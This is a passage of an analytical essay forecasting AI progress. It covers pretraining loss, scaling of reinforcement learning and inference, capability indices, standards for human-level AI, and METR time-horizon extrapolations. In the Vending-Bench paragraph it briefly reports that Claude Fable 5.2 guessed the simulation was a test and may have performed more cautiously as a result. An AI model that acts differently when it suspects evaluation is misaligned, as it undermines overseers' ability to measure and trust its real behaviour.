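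Some recent evidence suggests that pretraining is now improving faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the losses OpenAI published for 13 models on the same sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

Part of the acceleration may be catching up. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research along with much more compute. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation.

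A backlog of research can produce a burst of progress only once, and the loss figures alone don't show how much of the improvement came from larger runs. These figures are a reason to take rates above 3x seriously, but extrapolating the 2026 pace to 2030 would be a mistake.

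## Estimating how much ability more compute buys

Estimating ability from effective compute takes two steps. Scaling laws give a fairly reliable estimate of pretraining loss from compute. Estimating ability from that loss is much harder, and since 2024 many of the gains in ability have come from methods that hardly affect pretraining loss.

### From compute to loss

The scaling law in the previous section has separate terms for model size and data. If a developer always chooses the best balance between the two, the law reduces to

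*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α)

*C* is training compute, and *A* and α are constants. *E*, the irreducible loss, remains because no model can predict with certainty which of several good words a writer will choose next. The second term is the reducible loss.

With an exponent α of 0.05, ten times as much compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Each further tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

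The exponent is uncertain, partly because a high *E* and a small exponent flatten the curve in much the same way. The Chinchilla study's formula implies an exponent of about 0.15, which would mean that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss above *E* by 29%, and each hundredfold increase halves it.

In the running example, effective compute rises by 3.8 to 5.3 orders of magnitude by the start of 2030, depending on the size of the run and the pace of algorithmic progress. At an exponent of 0.05, that cuts the reducible loss by 35% to 46%.

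### From loss to ability

A forecaster could know a 2030 model's exact loss and still not know what the model could do, because loss is an average over all the tokens in a text. In a computer program, most tokens, such as closing brackets and repeated names, are easy to predict, but a few depend on understanding what the program is for. A small drop in loss could come from slightly better predictions of the easy tokens or much better predictions of the hard ones.

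Abilities can also appear suddenly even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake means failure. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete the task 5% of the time. At 99% per step it will succeed 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it will succeed 90% of the time.

OpenAI's November 2026 disclosure, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, is the best public record that pairs loss with ability. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity (another name for loss) of its base models, which have only been pretrained. The table's third column converts each figure into the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token, calculated as e^(−loss).

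| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of correct token | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The model behind the original ChatGPT and one that solves problems mathematicians could not are ten percentage points apart. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels of loss. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

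OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before the 0.76 model began to solve them. That is better evidence than a comparison of two models on different tests, but it doesn't prove that lower loss caused the change because, as Zvi points out, many things about the models were improving at the same time.

The post lists four limits of the measure. Developers use different test data and training data, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It doesn't capture advances outside pretraining, notably step-by-step reasoning. Nobody knows the irreducible loss of the test data. OpenAI expects progress to look slower as models approach the irreducible loss, even though each small drop in loss may then bring a larger gain in ability.

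Working backwards from loss to compute is very hard because the floor, *E*, is unknown. If *E* is zero, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is 16% of the reducible loss and takes about 37 times as much effective compute at an exponent of 0.05. If *E* is 0.5, the same drop is 37% of the reducible loss and takes about 9,000 times as much.

Microsoft showed that two companies can compare their models if they share test data. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code OpenAI used and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies also use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Most developers use their own, so Microsoft suggests that they report loss per byte of text rather than per token.

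### The acceleration of 2026

OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times as fast in February 2026, according to Cotra and Denain of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a range of about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the newer pace but would take almost three years at the older one, so the choice of trend makes a big difference to a forecast.

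Steady growth in compute can't explain the break. If effective compute grows by the same factor each year, the reducible loss falls by the same percentage each year, so the absolute drop gets smaller. So either the research and investment that OpenAI credits for most of the acceleration must have changed pace, or OpenAI must have begun to use them better. OpenAI also says that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

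Over the whole period, though, the fall in loss is fairly close to what ordinary scaling could produce. If compute grows 5x a year, algorithms improve 3x a year and the exponent is 0.05, the reducible loss falls 13% a year. If *E* is 0.5, a model starting at GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 would drop by about 0.2 in four years. The actual drop to the 0.76 model was 0.23 in roughly that time. This fits the view that OpenAI fell behind in pretraining and then caught up. But the value of *E* is a guess, and if it were zero, the predicted drop would be 0.4.

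Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about the returns to AI scaling, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Zvi, who reports this, doubts it but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to using a small amount of test data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, a model that predicted the same text equally well would have about 5% more loss per token. That is roughly 0.045, or two years of progress at the older pace. Such an error would make the years before 2026 look too flat and the later acceleration too sharp, but it couldn't cause the drop in 2026. That drop could come from a shift in training data towards code, since the test data is all code.

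Anthropic's data makes it less likely that the acceleration is purely an artefact. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR's reading is that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This again suggests that some of OpenAI's acceleration was catching up.

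According to Techkoll, two measures of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's own index, did not speed up when OpenAI's loss began falling faster. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and that progress on this can raise test scores while loss hardly changes. OpenAI's gains may have come mostly from better use of output in 2024 and 2025, and more from pretraining in 2026. METR presents this only as a hypothesis, but it fits Anthropic's experience. Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved the abilities of Anthropic's models, including their ECI scores, with almost no change in loss. A sevenfold acceleration in loss therefore doesn't imply an equal acceleration in ability.

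### What happened with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The clearest case of lower loss not making models much more useful began in late 2024, when news reports said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed by their latest large training runs. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cites a report that OpenAI's Orion, intended as the successor to GPT-4, improved on it far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Anthropic had trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but had not released it.

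The research firm SemiAnalysis offered a different explanation for the missing Opus. It said the model had performed well, but Anthropic preferred to use it to generate training data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Large models are expensive to run, and Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus, compared with $15 for Sonnet. Understanding AI considers both explanations partly right, because a dramatically better model would have found buyers even at a high price, at a time when OpenAI had just begun selling a $200-a-month subscription.

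OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The model was generally considered a disappointment, and customers noticed little benefit from the larger training run. According to Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. But the extra compute did lower the model's loss, as a scaling law would predict. On OpenAI's loss measure, GPT-4.5 scores about the same as GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, while OpenAI's other models barely improved on GPT-4 until the end of 2025.

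GPT-5 followed in the summer of 2025 with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much as the one before, and continuing that pattern would have taken about 1e27 FLOP. According to You's estimates, OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and would have had to use about half of them for three months, but it needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. Reinforcement learning offered similar gains for much less compute, so OpenAI could release a better model that summer instead of waiting another year.

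Serving a very large model was also a problem. Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, argued that models served on Nvidia's older eight-chip servers have to stay fairly small or become more expensive, because those servers link only 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes of memory. Google's and Amazon's systems already linked 6 to 8 terabytes. Nvidia's newer server racks link 14 to 20, but few were in operation yet. Nesov predicted that OpenAI would probably have to keep the smaller GPT-5 as its flagship until it had enough of these racks, in mid to late 2026. GPT-6 Astra, trained with close to 1e27 FLOP, arrived in September 2026. You had not expected a pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027, though GPT-6 Astra's total probably includes a good deal of reinforcement learning.

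The episode is weak evidence that pretraining had stopped working. It better supports the view that one can't estimate a model's ability from a single large training run without knowing what training followed it and how much compute the model uses per answer. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar point in December 2024, in a passage quoted by Willison. He accepted that larger models were gaining less on hard tests than their predecessors had, but argued that scaling was continuing if one counted the compute used after training.

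### How reinforcement learning and inference scale

Pretraining gives a model feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens to solve a problem and receive a single score, right or wrong. The model also learns little if its attempts at a problem all fail or all succeed, so developers need a steady supply of problems that it solves only some of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore provides much less information per token, but it trains the model directly on finishing tasks.

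Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, expected the returns to reasoning to settle into a log-linear pattern, in which every tenfold increase in compute yields roughly the same gain. Early tenfold increases added relatively little to total training compute. xAI's tenfold increase in reinforcement learning between Grok 3 and Grok 4 raised the total by only 43%. With the same pretraining, a second tenfold increase would quadruple the total, from 5e26 to about 2e27 FLOP, and a third would multiply that new total by almost nine.

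After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as total training compute. If each tenfold increase brings the same gain in ability, slowing growth from 10x a year to 5x would reduce the yearly gain by 30%. Slowing it to 1.5x, roughly the rate at which chips alone improve, would reduce the gain by more than 80%. Researchers at Epoch AI warned in 2025 that the then-current growth rates could not last much more than a year. Better training problems or methods could still raise the gain from each tenfold increase.

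A developer can also use more compute on each answer by letting the model reason for longer or try several times. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success, and 100 give more than 99%. This works best in programming and mathematics, where a program can pick out the correct attempt. Without a reliable check, the user has no good way to choose among the answers.

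Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that recent progress probably didn't come mainly from spending ever more on inference per task. Such progress would soon become unaffordable because inference costs, unlike training costs, recur with every answer. A reader of the essay proposed checking whether inference costs are doubling faster than the time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time). If both double at the same rate, the cost per hour of human work replaced stays the same.

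The essay *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons that spending on compute can rise. The first is that longer tasks take more compute, just as they take a person more hours. The second, spending more and more on the same task, is less sustainable. In a reply, Ord agrees that the two should be treated separately and says that the first looks even better than the essay suggests. For some models, the time horizon grows as about the fifth power of compute, so doubling the compute would multiply the horizon by 32. At high spending, the curves flatten and extra compute adds little.

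Ord also found that extra reinforcement learning improved OpenAI's models at some prices but not others. Apart from o1-preview, which was worse throughout, the models' cost curves cross, so a newer model can cost more than an older one for tasks of some lengths. A forecast should therefore compare models at a stated cost per task, because a record score at unlimited cost may reflect a bigger budget as much as a better model.

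### What the capabilities index shows

Epoch AI's index combines the results of 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Combining them gets around the fact that no single test can compare models from 2022 and 2026, because early models fail the hard tests and recent ones get nearly full marks on the easy ones. The statistical method estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the models together. In the maths index that Epoch AI built in the same style, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

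σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. On the ECI scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150.

Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year, and at that rate the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 would have taken almost four years to close. Reasoning models have gained 14 points a year.

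In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether this was a real acceleration. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Each curve was fitted only to earlier data, then judged on how well it predicted the following six months. For three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and the maths index), a single straight line did worse than curves that speed up. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, did best overall. They showed a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by progress two to three times as fast as for other models.

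The test is good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence about why it did or what will happen next. Several accelerating curves fitted each measure about equally well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. Developers began using more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months, which makes their effects hard to separate. All three measures also emphasize programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The coding test that showed no acceleration had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

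*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread that began in 2024, breaks the index down by company. The frontier's pace doubled in 2024 because the pace doubled at OpenAI, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025. Since each company sped up once, by a similar factor, nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may simply have reached Anthropic later. Some people instead attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents helping with AI research, which METR has studied at the company. If nostalgebraist is right, a forecaster who expects a third acceleration because there have been two is counting the same change twice.

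### Compute or research ideas

The events of 2025 and 2026 support two accounts of what drives progress. The first is that ability follows compute, and that progress in pretraining paused because labs were waiting for hardware. GPT-4.5's low loss supports this, as does the return of rapid pretraining gains once OpenAI had larger clusters. Nesov's prediction from server memory also came out about right, even though it left out the effect of new ideas.

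The case that ideas matter rests on examples where more compute did not reliably produce a better model. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 after a smaller pretraining run. Grok 4 had the largest known training run of its time but was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says xAI tried to "brute force" a result. Reasoning was itself a research idea, and if nostalgebraist is right, when each company began using it at scale mattered more than a steady rise in compute. Pachocki also argues that deep learning has a long history of simple insights that people missed for years. OpenAI thinks AI might find many such insights in pretraining as soon as 2027.

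These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because finding ideas takes compute too. You says that developers use a great deal of it on experiments to find the best training recipe. Some ideas are also worth using only in large runs, so a laboratory limited to small runs might reject them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, close to their current scale, so this dependence on scale would inflate their estimates only a little.

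The evidence is enough to reject the simplest version of each view. Grok 4 shows that a forecaster can't rank models released in the same year by training compute alone. But a year or so of rapid progress without larger pretraining runs is weak evidence that such progress will continue for five years, especially since reinforcement learning and inference compute grew quickly during that time. If ability kept rising at the same pace for several years without growth in training compute, that would distinguish the two accounts most clearly, but this has not happened yet.

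### The running example in index points

The index can be used to convert effective compute directly, if roughly, into ability. With training compute growing 5x a year and algorithms improving 3x, effective compute rises by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year. A gain of 6 index points a year is then about 5 points per order of magnitude, and a gain of 14 points a year is about 12. The table applies both rates from mid-2025 to the start of 2030, assuming algorithms still improve 3x a year. It includes the 3e28 FLOP run that would follow if investors stopped paying for more expensive runs in 2028.

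| Largest run at the start of 2030 | Gain at the rate without reasoning | Gain at the rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 3e28 FLOP | 20 points | 47 points |
| 1e29 FLOP | 23 points | 53 points |
| 2.6e29 FLOP | 25 points | 58 points |
| 7e29 FLOP | 27 points | 63 points |

For comparison, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. Moving from the slower-rate column to the faster one more than doubles the gain, while a run 23 times as large adds only about a third. Using 2.1x instead of 3x for algorithmic progress changes the totals very little, provided that the forecaster uses the same figure for the past and the future. Slower algorithmic progress means less effective compute in 2030, but also that each past order of magnitude of effective compute brought a larger gain in ability.

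The faster column assumes that reinforcement learning and better use of inference keep adding as much each year as they have since 2024. That is optimistic if the compute used for them can grow only as fast as total compute from now on. The slower column assumes that they add nothing more, which is too pessimistic. If progress continued at 14 points a year until the end of 2027 and then fell back to 6, the gain by the start of 2030 would be 47 points, enough to go from GPT-5's level to about 197. The index ranks models only against one another, so we need a separate standard to tell whether 197 is above or below human level.

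## Deciding what counts as matching humans and how far away it is

Forecasters use at least five standards for human-level AI, which differ in the people and tasks they count. The best models of late 2026 arguably meet the loosest standard but clearly fail the strictest.

### The standards in use

Two of the standards come from Bengio and colleagues: outperforming people in many critical domains, and matching them in most cognitive work. An AI could meet either standard and still fall well short of people in some areas.

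A stricter standard covers all remote work, meaning any job a person can do entirely through a computer. In 2023, the forecasters Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil compared their timelines using a version of this standard, AI that could automate 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Employers already judge and pay for such work, so this standard is easier to test than one based on "cognitive tasks".

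Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. It must handle every kind of cognitive task an ordinary person can, but it doesn't have to match a specialist. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those of great scientists. According to The Free Press Journal's *It's Soon* (2026), Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

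A system that proved great theorems but could not run a small shop would fail Legg's standard, though it might count towards the first. A system could pass Legg's standard by doing every ordinary job competently, but it would still fail Hassabis's if it never had an original idea.

### One system against five standards

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a good test case because it tops the Epoch Capabilities Index. Zvi gives its score as 173.4 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. That is about 23 points above GPT-5, so the index has already risen roughly as much as it would have by 2030 under the slower of the earlier projections.

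Claude models are most impressive in mathematics and the sciences closest to it, where they have done work that hardly anyone alive could have done. Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and a team of 1,000 agents took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that, in the same month, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

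Models are also very strong at well-defined programming. They usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

The Remote Labor Index is a broader test. It gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

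If the odds of success kept growing at the same exponential rate, the score would reach 90% in August 2027 and 99% in mid-2028. But two data points are too few to establish a curve, and the last few per cent of projects may be the hardest. The index also leaves out work that involves dealing with clients or colleagues, so even a perfect score would not show that AI could do all remote work.

Results from other office work are weaker. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an Epoch employee. Fable 5.2 scored only 7.2% on a benchmark of legal work. On Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine business, it paid 40% more for stock than other models and struggled with memory. It also correctly guessed that the simulation was a test, so some of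 its poor result may reflect caution rather than lack of ability.

AI is getting better at physical work, but from a low base. Fable 5.2 has controlled robots that solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. On RoboDojo, which simulates a two-armed robot, it beat most AI systems built specifically for robots. These are short demonstrations, far short of a day's work on a building site. All five standards mainly concern cognitive work, so AI could meet any of them and still leave many jobs to people.

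| Standard | Compared with | Does Fable 5.2 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Many critical domains | People working in those domains | Arguably, if mathematics and programming count |
| Most cognitive tasks | People in general | Unclear, because nobody has an agreed list of tasks |
| Minimal AGI | A typical person, with no ordinary gaps | No, given its trouble with memory and negotiation |
| All remote work | Professionals | No, since it fails most freelance projects |
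| Full range of human abilities | The best human minds | No |

Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". OpenAI's best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is jagged too. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes it as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted.

The ability to do all remote work is probably the best of the five standards for a forecast, because it is fairly easy to test and AI that met it would matter a great deal. But none of the standards includes an estimate of the FLOP needed to meet it. There are three main ways to estimate that number or forecast without it.

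### Starting from biology

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nature has produced human intelligence at least once, so Cotra used the amount of computation that process required as a guide.

The low estimate comes from one person's learning. If the brain performs about 1e15 FLOP per second, it performs 1e24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or 32 years. The high estimate comes from evolution. A population of about 1e21 animals with nervous systems, averaging 1e4 FLOP per second each, performs 1e41 FLOP over 1e16 seconds.

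Cotra put most weight on estimates between these two. Three of them start from a neural network that performs about as much computation per second as a brain:

training compute = FLOP per second × seconds of experience per training example × number of examples

The middle term depends on how long the model has to act before it finds out whether it did well. If that takes an hour rather than a second, the training compute required rises 3,600-fold. Another estimate bases the number of parameters on the size of the human genome, about 750 megabytes.

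Cotra gave the three neural-network estimates 65% of the weight, the genome and evolution estimates 10% each, and the lifetime learning estimate 5%. The remaining 10% covered the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough. The resulting median date was around 2050. In 2022, Cotra moved it to about 2040, partly because AI that automated research would be transformative even if it could not do everything else, and partly because training on short examples looked more promising than before.

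GPT-4 used about 20 times as much compute as the lifetime estimate and was not at human level, so that estimate was too low, at least with the methods of 2023. The report also assumed that algorithms would improve too slowly. It expected the compute requirement to halve every two to three years, which would reduce it by a factor of 10 to 32 in a decade. Algorithmic progress of 3x a year would reduce it by a factor of 59,000 over the same period.

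At that rate, the running example's 2.6e29 FLOP run at the start of 2030 would equal about 1.5e34 FLOP with 2020 methods. This is ten orders of magnitude above the lifetime figure and almost seven below the evolutionary one. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023) used 1e36 FLOP, also with 2020 methods, as a best guess of the compute needed to train AI that could do all cognitive tasks, which is 65 times more than the run would have. If effective compute kept growing 15x a year, developers would reach that level about a year and a half later.

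Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that the amount of computation nature used is no guide to what engineers will need, because they build things differently. That seems to me too strong as a reason to ignore the estimates altogether, but

 a range of 17 orders of magnitude can't produce a date without a great deal of further judgement.

### Starting from loss

The Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published at Epoch AI in 2023, measures a model by how long a passage it can write before a judge can tell it from human writing. They argue that a model that can imitate whole scientific papers this well can do the intellectual work of writing them.

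The larger a model's reducible loss, the more evidence each token gives the judge:

length of passage = *s* × ln(odds) / reducible loss

Here the odds are how sure the judge needs to be, and *s* is the amount of text a human judge needs divided by the amount a perfect judge needs. For a 10,000-token paper, odds of 10 to 1 and *s* = 50, the reducible loss has to fall to about 0.0115. By the Chinchilla formula, that would take roughly 6e32 FLOP with 2022 methods. If algorithms improve 3x a year from then on, the 2.6e29 FLOP run in 2030 would be equivalent to about 1.4e33 FLOP with 2022 methods, which is enough.

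But with *s* = 10, the requirement exceeds 1e37 FLOP. Nobody knows *s* precisely, and changing it from 50 to 10 shifts the requirement by more than four orders of magnitude. The irreducible loss is also uncertain.

Barnett and Besiroglu intended the result as an upper bound, because a model might do excellent research without writing like a person. OpenAI's models support this reading, since reasoning made them far more useful while their pretraining loss barely changed.

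### Starting from the length of tasks

Forecasters can use time horizons to extrapolate AI ability directly, without using compute. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. METR then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

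A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the agent is often several times faster. The agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

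The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time needed to reach a longer horizon is

months = 3.6 × log₂(target length / 27 hours)

A working month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings away, or about 9.5 months, which puts it in September 2027. A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away, or about 22 months, which puts it in autumn 2028.

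### How far to trust the extrapolation

Half of all attempts fail at the 50% horizon, which is the first objection Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, raises in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. How much this matters depends on the use. A researcher who can check results quickly may be happy with 50%, but a company that sends work straight to customers would not be.

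Claude Mythos Preview, an early 2026 model, had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success and four hours at 80%. On a logistic curve, these figures mean that halving the length of a task doubles the odds of success. For 99% success, or odds of 99 to 1, tasks would have to be 99 times shorter than at 50%, so a 27-hour horizon would shrink to 16 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar, in which case the delay between reaching a given horizon at 50% and reaching it at higher reliability is a fixed number of doublings.

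| Assumption | Months to a working month | Months to a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success, doubling every 3.6 months | 9.5 | 22 |
| 80% success, same pace | 17 | 30 |
| 99% success, same pace | 33 | 46 |
| 50% success, doubling every 6.4 months | 17 | 40 |

The last row uses the average pace since 2019. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time is 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The essay *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. Doubling every 3.6 months is still 10x a year, so the predicted slowdown had not happened by November 2026.

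Estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because there were too few long tasks. The January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had completed only 5 of them under timed conditions, and METR estimated the length of the others.

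*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to only about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

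Equal multiples of human time may also not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models were still in that easier range in 2024, so a trend fitted to data from that year onward probably overstates the underlying pace. Outside that range, difficulty rose close to linearly with the logarithm of time, as the extrapolation requires.

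### Whether the tasks resemble work

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing about AI's effect on real jobs. Its tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people, and are rarely ruined by a single mistake. On the messier half of the tasks in the original study, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin also estimates that about a third of the tasks from HCAST, the benchmark's main source, had public solutions that models could have seen in training.

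METR accepts much of the first criticism. It says on its methods page that the tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. It adds that the human times reflect someone new to a project, such as a recent hire, rather than an experienced employee. But METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, starting from different levels.

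Those levels affect when AI would meet the broader standards. If the horizon in some domain is 100 times shorter than in software but grows equally fast, that domain is two years behind. AI would meet Legg's standard only after matching humans in the slowest ordinary domain, but it could meet Bengio and colleagues' standard after matching them in enough of the faster ones.

Witkin also objects to the human times. METR recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks, had about three successful attempts per task and paid by the hour, which rewards slow work. It also paid bonuses for speed, so the direction of the bias is unclear. If all the times were too long by the same proportion, the horizons would be too long but the growth rate would be right. The growth rate would be wrong if, for example, more skilled people had done the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for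 that without more data from METR.

Marcus adds that software is not general intelligence and that exponential growth always ends. METR replies to the second point that it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and that an exponential fitted the original data much better than a straight line did. This fairly defends the curve so far, but it can't show when growth will stop. Marcus also guessed in May 2026 that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index. Fable 5.2, a later model, scored 41.3%, which doesn't refute his guess about Mythos but does show how quickly a low score can become out of date.

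METR's November tests included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning helps less with such work, which is hard to score.

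### Evidence from OpenAI and Google

Data on how AI companies use their own models avoid some of these problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

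In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares such data with the benchmark. He finds a horizon at 80% success of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data and the capabilities index are 41 and 33 times as long. METR had expected up to about a tenfold gap, because people who know a project work faster than newcomers.

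The gap is smaller at 50% success. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two October figures crosses 50% at a task length of about 2.2 hours, so METR's 27 hours is about 12 times as long. The same calculation for March gives 50 minutes, which implies a doubling time of five months. But the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents now complete many more long tasks but still fail a surprising number of short ones.

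Naam is therefore right that nobody should use the benchmark horizon to estimate what AI can do at work without help, especially where reliability matters. The claim that real progress is much slower is less certain, because researchers choose their agents' tasks and probably assign harder ones as the agents improve, which would hide some of the gains.

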